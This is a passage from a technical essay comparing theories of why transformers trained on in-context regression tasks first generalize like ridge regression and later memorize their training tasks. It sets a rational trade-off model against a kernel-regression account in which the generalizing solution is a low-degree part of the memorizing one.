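where σ² is the noise variance and c is the number of training sequences divided by the product of d and the context length. The gap shrinks steadily as tasks are added and disappears when there are as many tasks as dimensions. With fewer tasks, some directions never occur in the training vectors. The network can exploit this on old tasks, but new tasks will use those directions too.

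This network can't represent M, whose weights depend exponentially on each stored vector's squared error. It can adapt to the directions that the training vectors cover, but it can't pick out a single vector. Its threshold is therefore far lower than a transformer's. For 8-dimensional vectors, the formula gives a threshold of 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues' main transformer had a threshold of at least 16,384. Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the dimension.

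Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with attention and feed-forward layers, and these switched at slightly fewer tasks than dimensions. But with 80 dimensions, these transformers may have had too little data to learn M, since they saw only 64,000 different sequences, repeated many times, compared with 128 million for Raventós and colleagues.

The theory describes only the end of training on a fixed dataset, so it does not cover races or transience. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows the losses during training. With 10-dimensional inputs, the loss on new tasks rose with 10 training tasks and fell steadily with 100. The training loss fell in both cases.

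### Could the rational model absorb these thresholds?

The 64 networks near the lower threshold split into two groups, as Nguyen and Reddy's networks did, instead of all showing the smooth blend that the rational model predicts. But at the boundary between G<sub>2</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, individual networks change gradually. Wurgaft and colleagues may have seen smooth changes in the balls-and-urns task partly because order doesn't matter there, so the network doesn't need to form an induction head.

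Treating each trained network as a random draw from the posterior, as Mingard and colleagues did in 2020 when they compared training with Bayesian inference, could explain the split. A weight of 0.5 on M would then mean that half of the networks memorize. But the rational model's central equation, which Wurgaft and colleagues tested, predicts a single network's output as an average. The two interpretations can't both be right for the same boundary.

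The upper threshold conflicts with the formula for the crossover time, N\*, which is infinite only if M has no advantage in loss. M does seem to have an advantage here, because an ideal M<sub>2</sub> has a lower loss than G<sub>2</sub> over the whole range of D for which Gibson and colleagues compared them.

The model could accommodate the threshold by replacing the ideal M with the best memorizing predictor that the network can actually implement. As the network memorizes a smaller share of the chains, this predictor's advantage over G shrinks, and at the upper threshold, D<sub>2</sub>, it reaches zero. If the advantage shrinks in proportion to D<sub>2</sub> − D, as the straight-line fall in memorized chains suggests, and the complexity penalty changes little near the threshold, then

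$$N^* \propto \left(\frac{1}{D_2 - D}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5, this gives the inverse-square growth that Gibson and colleagues found. The match is only suggestive, because the model does not require α to be 0.5, and they measured when memorization starts instead of when it is half complete. D<sub>2</sub> would also have to come from a separate study of the network's capacity.

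A rational model can account for changes in circuit speed more easily. Its prior already includes the training procedure's biases, so slowing the generalizing circuit lowers the prior of G<sub>2</sub>, and the threshold should rise. But compressing the predictors' code would not reveal this change in the prior. Researchers would have to infer the new prior from the network's behaviour, and a prior chosen this way could explain almost any shift in the threshold.

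The model would remain testable if researchers estimated the new prior from one measurement and used it to predict another. In the four-strategy example above, doubling G<sub>2</sub>'s penalty doubles the lower threshold, as in the experiment with the slowed circuit. With α at 0.5, doubling the penalty also makes G<sub>2</sub> take four times as many steps to form when there are many chains. Gibson and colleagues also trained slowed networks on many chains and saw G<sub>2</sub> form later, so researchers could check whether the delay matches this prediction.

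## Is the generalizing strategy an unfinished version of the memorizing one?

Every explanation so far treats the memorizing predictor (M) and the generalizing predictor (G) as competing strategies. Turnbull and Simon argue that training leads only towards M, and that G is roughly a half-learned M. They derive this for kernel regression, a simpler learner than a transformer, and test one consequence on transformers.

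The earlier example with two urns shows how this could work, although Turnbull and Simon's analysis covers only regression. One urn is 80% red and the other is 20% red. For contexts of a given length, M's prediction forms an S-shaped curve plotted against the share of reds, flattening near 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a learner can so far fit only a straight line. The line that best fits M on the training urns depends only on the mean and variance of their proportions. After three reds and one blue, this line gives red a probability of 0.67, the same as G, while M gives 0.76. After 60 reds in 100 draws from a new urn, it gives 0.60, the same as G, while M gives 0.80. The learner therefore generalizes to the new urn even though it was fitting M.

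### What kernel regression learns first

Kernel regression makes a prediction by comparing a new input with every training input. A fixed function K, the kernel, scores how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_i a_i\, K(z, z_i)$$

Here z is a whole context, including the query, and the weights a<sub>i</sub> are chosen to fit the training answers. Most neural networks also learn features, meaning that training changes the quantities they compute from the input. Kernel regression can't do this because its kernel is fixed. It is still a useful model of neural networks because very wide networks, with suitable starting weights, train in nearly the same way.

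Each kernel has a set of basic patterns called eigenfunctions, and M can be written as a sum of them. An eigenfunction φ<sub>i</sub> has an eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub> (not the local learning coefficient) and satisfies

$$\text{average over } z' \text{ of } K(z, z')\,\phi_i(z') = \lambda_i\, \phi_i(z)$$

Averaging the pattern over similar inputs returns the same pattern, multiplied by its eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub>. A slowly varying pattern is largely preserved and has a large eigenvalue, while one that fluctuates quickly mostly cancels out.

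The eigenvalues determine the order of learning. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, calculate that the average share of a component that kernel regression has learned is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

where κ falls as the number of training examples grows. Suppose two components have eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.0001. When κ is 0.001, the learner has 91% of one and 9% of the other. When κ has fallen to 0.00001, it has 99.9% and 91%. This tendency to learn components with larger eigenvalues first is called spectral bias.

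Simon and colleagues also prove that the shares, summed over all the eigenfunctions, can't exceed the number of training examples. With few examples, the learner therefore mostly learns components with larger eigenvalues, including many that don't help to predict the answer, and it needs more examples to learn a component with a small eigenvalue.

### Regression, one degree at a time

For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon study, the eigenfunctions in the regression task are approximately polynomials in the numbers that make up the context. The degree of a polynomial is how many of these numbers it multiplies together, and higher degrees have smaller eigenvalues. M contains only odd degrees, and each brings in a new statistic of the training tasks:

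| Degree | What the terms use | New statistic of the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query alone | Mean |
| 3 | The query and products of inputs with their targets | Covariance |
| 5 | The query and pairs of those products | Skewness |
| 7 | The query and triples of those products | Kurtosis |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. For a normal distribution, skewness, excess kurtosis and all the higher statistics in this series are zero, so the mean and covariance describe it completely. Any finite random sample of tasks has some skewness and excess kurtosis by chance, and M uses them.

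Suppose that a context has ℓ examples, that the vectors have d dimensions, and that each input coordinate has variance 1/d. If the training tasks have mean **μ** and vary equally in all directions, the learner's prediction after degree three is approximately

$$\hat f_3(z) = \mathbf{x}_{\text{query}} \cdot \left[\boldsymbol{\mu} + \frac{d}{\ell + d + 1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i \mathbf{x}_i - \frac{\ell}{d}\,\boldsymbol{\mu}\right)\right]$$

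On average, the sum of y<sub>i</sub>**x**<sub>i</sub> equals ℓ/d times the true task vector, so the expression in square brackets lies a fraction ℓ/(ℓ + d + 1) of the way from the average training task to the true task. This holds whether or not the true task was in the training set. With long contexts, the expression is close to ridge regression, which is G.

Learning then has three phases. The learner first uses the average training task for every context. Next it learns the degree-three terms and generalizes. Finally, it learns the higher-degree terms, which pull its predictions towards the nearest training tasks, and its error on new tasks rises. Its error on training tasks falls throughout, because each phase approximates M better than the one before.

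The second phase takes about ℓ²d²/2 contexts to complete, because roughly that many degree-two eigenfunctions have larger eigenvalues. With 16 examples and 8 dimensions, that is about 8,000 contexts.

This answers two questions that the rational model leaves open. The theory accounts for the constant answer at the start of training without an extra hypothesis, because that answer is the degree-one part of M. It also explains why a learner that falls short of M should resemble G and not some other simple predictor. Replacing the D stored tasks in M's prior with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance turns M exactly into ridge regression, with the training tasks' mean and covariance in place of the true ones.

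However, dropping the higher statistics isn't quite the same as dropping the higher degrees, because ridge regression also has terms above degree three. These terms correct for the uneven spread of inputs in a short context. With 16 examples and 8 dimensions, the degree-three estimate moves only 64% of the way to the true task, and by a rough calculation, its squared error on new tasks would be about ten times that of ridge regression. Adding one degree-five term, which also helps on new tasks, would move the estimate another 21% of the way.

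Transformers can come much closer to ridge regression than the degree-three formula does. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that feature-learning networks acquire the useful degree-five term earlier than its eigenvalue suggests. It is therefore more plausible that transformers ignore the higher statistics of the tasks than that they compute only low-degree polynomials.

### Generalizing without learning features

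Turnbull and Simon tested the theory on kernel regression with 16 tasks in 5 dimensions. The predicted curves, which were not fitted to the training curves, closely matched the measured errors up to 50,000 contexts, the most they could run. But memorization would have taken far more data, so the later rise in error is only a prediction for this learner. They also adjusted the inputs in each context to be evenly spread in all directions, which turns ridge regression into a degree-three formula and makes G easier to match.

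They then used random-feature networks, which have two layers, the first frozen at random values, so that training changes only the output weights. With 8 tasks in 4 dimensions, the error on new tasks dropped below M's somewhere between 100,000 and a million contexts into training. It was lowest once the network had fully learned the degree-three component. After about 10 million contexts, the network began to learn degree-five terms and the error rose back towards M's.

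These networks have no attention or learned circuits, so transience doesn't require competition between circuits. Such competition may still occur in transformers, where researchers have found the circuits and changed the outcome by slowing one of them.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a random-feature network on just four tasks in three dimensions. They chose the four task vectors to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, which makes them the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each context had 96 examples. The network began to generalize after about a million contexts and predicted new tasks almost perfectly. It showed no sign of memorizing the four vectors when training ended after more than 800 million contexts.

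A program for M would need to store only 12 numbers here, so its length can't explain the delay. But this example is weaker evidence against the rational model than it seems, because G is already very accurate after 96 examples, which leaves M little advantage in loss. The experiment was also run only once, and Turnbull and Simon expect that this network would eventually memorize too.

They also varied the number of tasks from 1 to 1,024, in 8 dimensions. With up to 4 tasks, the random-feature networks did about as badly as M on new tasks, and they kept improving until there were about 64. Although this resembles the usual effect of task diversity, memorization didn't cause it, because they stopped each run once the network had learned the degree-three part, long before it could memorize. Networks with few tasks did badly because those tasks had the wrong covariance. Four vectors can't span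 eight dimensions, and the degree-three predictor ignores any direction in which the training tasks don't vary.

The result is therefore closer to the threshold that Lu and colleagues derived for linear attention, which depends on the number of dimensions, than to the thresholds of thousands of tasks in transformers. The equations in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) show that a single layer of linear attention has the same degree-three form. It multiplies the query by a trained matrix and then by the sum of y<sub>i</sub>**x**<sub>i</sub>. It can't represent M because it has none of the higher-degree terms.

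Feature learning can save a lot of data, even if it isn't necessary. Gu and colleagues compared two attention models on tasks where the target is a nonlinear function of **w**·**x**. One applied a fixed nonlinear transformation to the inputs before attention, and the other learned a nonlinear transformation after it. The model that learned its transformation usually needed fewer training sequences. It also needed a context length proportional to the number of dimensions, d, whereas the fixed model needed about d<sup>k</sup> examples to recover the degree-k part of the function. With 100 dimensions, the degree-two part would take hundreds of examples with the learned transformation and tens of thousands with the fixed one. But when there were few tasks and plenty of training data, the fixed model could reach a lower error on the training tasks.

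### Changing the statistics of the tasks

If memorization depends on the higher statistics of the training tasks, removing those statistics should delay it, even with the same number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, which compared 12-layer transformers trained on three sets of 256 vectors. Unlike kernels, these networks learn features. The vectors had 8 dimensions, each context had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Training lasted 300,000 steps with batches of 64 sequences, a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

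They adjusted all three sets of vectors to have a mean of exactly zero and the same variance in every direction. One set was otherwise an ordinary random draw. They built the other two from 128 vectors and their negatives, which makes the skewness and every other odd-order statistic zero. In one of these two, they cut the fourth-order statistics to 0.3 of their starting size, and in the other they almost eliminated them. They also pushed the sixth-order statistics of both symmetric sets towards zero.

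| Training set | Size of third-order statistics | Size of fourth-order statistics | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalized, then memorized first |
| Fourth order reduced | 0 | 2.39 | Generalized for longer, then memorized |
| Fourth order removed | 0 | At most 0.002 | Generalized until training ended |

All three networks approached ridge regression early in training, then began to depart from it in the predicted order. The ordinary set has skewness, which M can use through degree-five terms. In the set with reduced fourth-order statistics, M has nothing to use until degree seven, and in the last set it has almost nothing until even higher degrees. M's error on new tasks differs only slightly between the sets, so it doesn't explain why the departures began at different times.

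The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay came from weakening the fourth-order statistics and how much from making the set symmetric. Testing a symmetric set with unchanged fourth-order statistics would have separated the two effects. In kernel regression, a component's eigenvalue mainly determines when the learner acquires it, and its size determines how much it changes the predictions. Cutting the fourth-order statistics to 0.3 should therefore make the first rise in error smaller, but not necessarily later. The comparison between the two symmetric sets is less confounded and clearly supports the theory.

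Other kinds of networks also learn simple statistics first, although the evidence mostly concerns statistics of the inputs, not of a set of tasks. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers rely on means and covariances early in training and use higher-order statistics later. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order in networks that generate images.

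*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) also found a parallel to transience. Early in training, networks did well on artificial data that matched only the low-order statistics of their training set, but they later lost this ability. The cause is still uncertain. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, suggests that networks may just learn the most common patterns first, and low-order statistics may happen to capture those patterns in natural data.

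### Could the rational model predict the delay?

M stores the same number of vectors in every condition, so the rational model could explain these delays only if M's loss advantage, ΔL, were smaller for the altered sets.

A program could store a symmetric set in half the space by storing 128 vectors and generating their negatives. If the compression software exploited this symmetry, the rational model would predict that the networks memorize the symmetric sets sooner, but the networks memorized them later or not at all.

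Turnbull and Simon don't report ΔL, but most of it follows from how they built the training sets. G's squared error is a quadratic function of the task vector, so its average over a training set depends only on the set's mean and covariance. All three sets have the same mean and covariance, so G has the same average loss on each.

M's loss also barely differs across conditions if it is measured in log probabilities and summed over a sequence. M loses about 5.5 (ln 256) more than a predictor given the task from the start, because M has to identify one vector out of 256. This holds whenever 16 examples are enough to identify the vector, and with so little noise they almost always are. By a rough calculation, G loses about 15 more than the same predictor. M's advantage is therefore close to 10 per sequence in every condition, and the rational model predicts nearly the same crossover time for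 all three.

The differences could be somewhat larger with squared error, because M's error after the first few examples depends on how the vectors are arranged. Researchers could calculate ΔL and the compressed size for each set before training, then check whether one choice of α, β and γ predicts all three delays. The formula will fail this test unless ΔL is much smaller for the symmetric sets.

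The failure would lie more in the measure of complexity than in the trade-off itself. Kernel regression with a ridge penalty makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learner whose prior favours functions built from patterns with large eigenvalues. It also balances accuracy against simplicity, but it counts a function as simple if the function needs only low-degree terms, however long its program is. By this measure, M is harder to learn for the set without fourth-order statistics, even though the table for that set isn't any longer.

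### Half-learned or half-mixed?

The two accounts also differ about what a network computes while it moves from G to M. Let f<sub>5</sub>, f<sub>7</sub> and so on be the parts of M that G lacks. In the rational model, the same weight p multiplies all of them:

$$G + p\,(f_5 + f_7 + \dots)$$

In the kernel account, each part has its own weight, and the lower degrees are ahead of the higher ones:

$$G + p_5 f_5 + p_7 f_7 + \dots, \qquad p_5 > p_7 > \dots$$

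Suppose f<sub>5</sub> and f<sub>7</sub> account for equal shares of the squared difference between M and G, and the learner has 91% of f<sub>5</sub> and 9% of f<sub>7</sub>. Its relative distance is 0.5, the same as for an even blend of M and G. But even the best blend would differ from the learner's predictions by a squared error equal to 17% of the squared difference between M and G.

The close match between relative distance and the rational model's weights therefore doesn't favour blending over truncation. The fit to the networks' outputs doesn't distinguish them either, because M and G are so similar on most training contexts that 17% of the difference between them is tiny. A better test would measure the mismatch halfway through the switch, as a share of the difference between M and G. Wurgaft and colleagues already have most of what this test requires, because they calculate the mismatch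 to decide when their model applies.

### How far the theory reaches

Turnbull and Simon analyse only linear regression with normally distributed inputs and tasks. They expect G to be a low-degree part of M in other settings too, but don't try to show it. The two-urn example suggests the idea could extend to balls and urns, where G's prediction is a linear function of the counts. It is less clear what a low-degree part of M would be in classification, where M ignores the context that G relies on.

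The method for finding the eigenfunctions has not been proved in general. It assumes that contexts have about the same overall size and that the kernel gives much less weight to each higher degree. For four common types of kernel, its results closely matched eigenfunctions computed numerically from 25,600 contexts. The formula for how much of each component the learner has acquired is also approximate, because it treats the eigenfunctions as independent normal variables. It failed for tasks with a single dimension but worked in higher dimensions.

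The theory predicts full learning curves for kernels, but only the order of events for transformers. As the number of tasks D grows, each chance departure from a normal distribution shrinks roughly as 1/√D, so more of the difference between M and G lies in high-degree terms. This would make the delay grow with D, but Turnbull and Simon don't derive how fast, so the theory can't yet replace the rational model's formula for the crossover time.

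The two accounts would be easier to tell apart if tasks were drawn from a non-Gaussian distribution. For example, every coordinate of a task vector could be either +1 or −1. Ridge regression would then no longer be the best predictor for new tasks, so G would be a different predictor. If Turnbull and Simon are right, a network should still approach ridge regression first, because ridge regression needs only the mean and covariance. The rational model, whose only hypotheses are M and G, predicts that the network will go straight to the new G.
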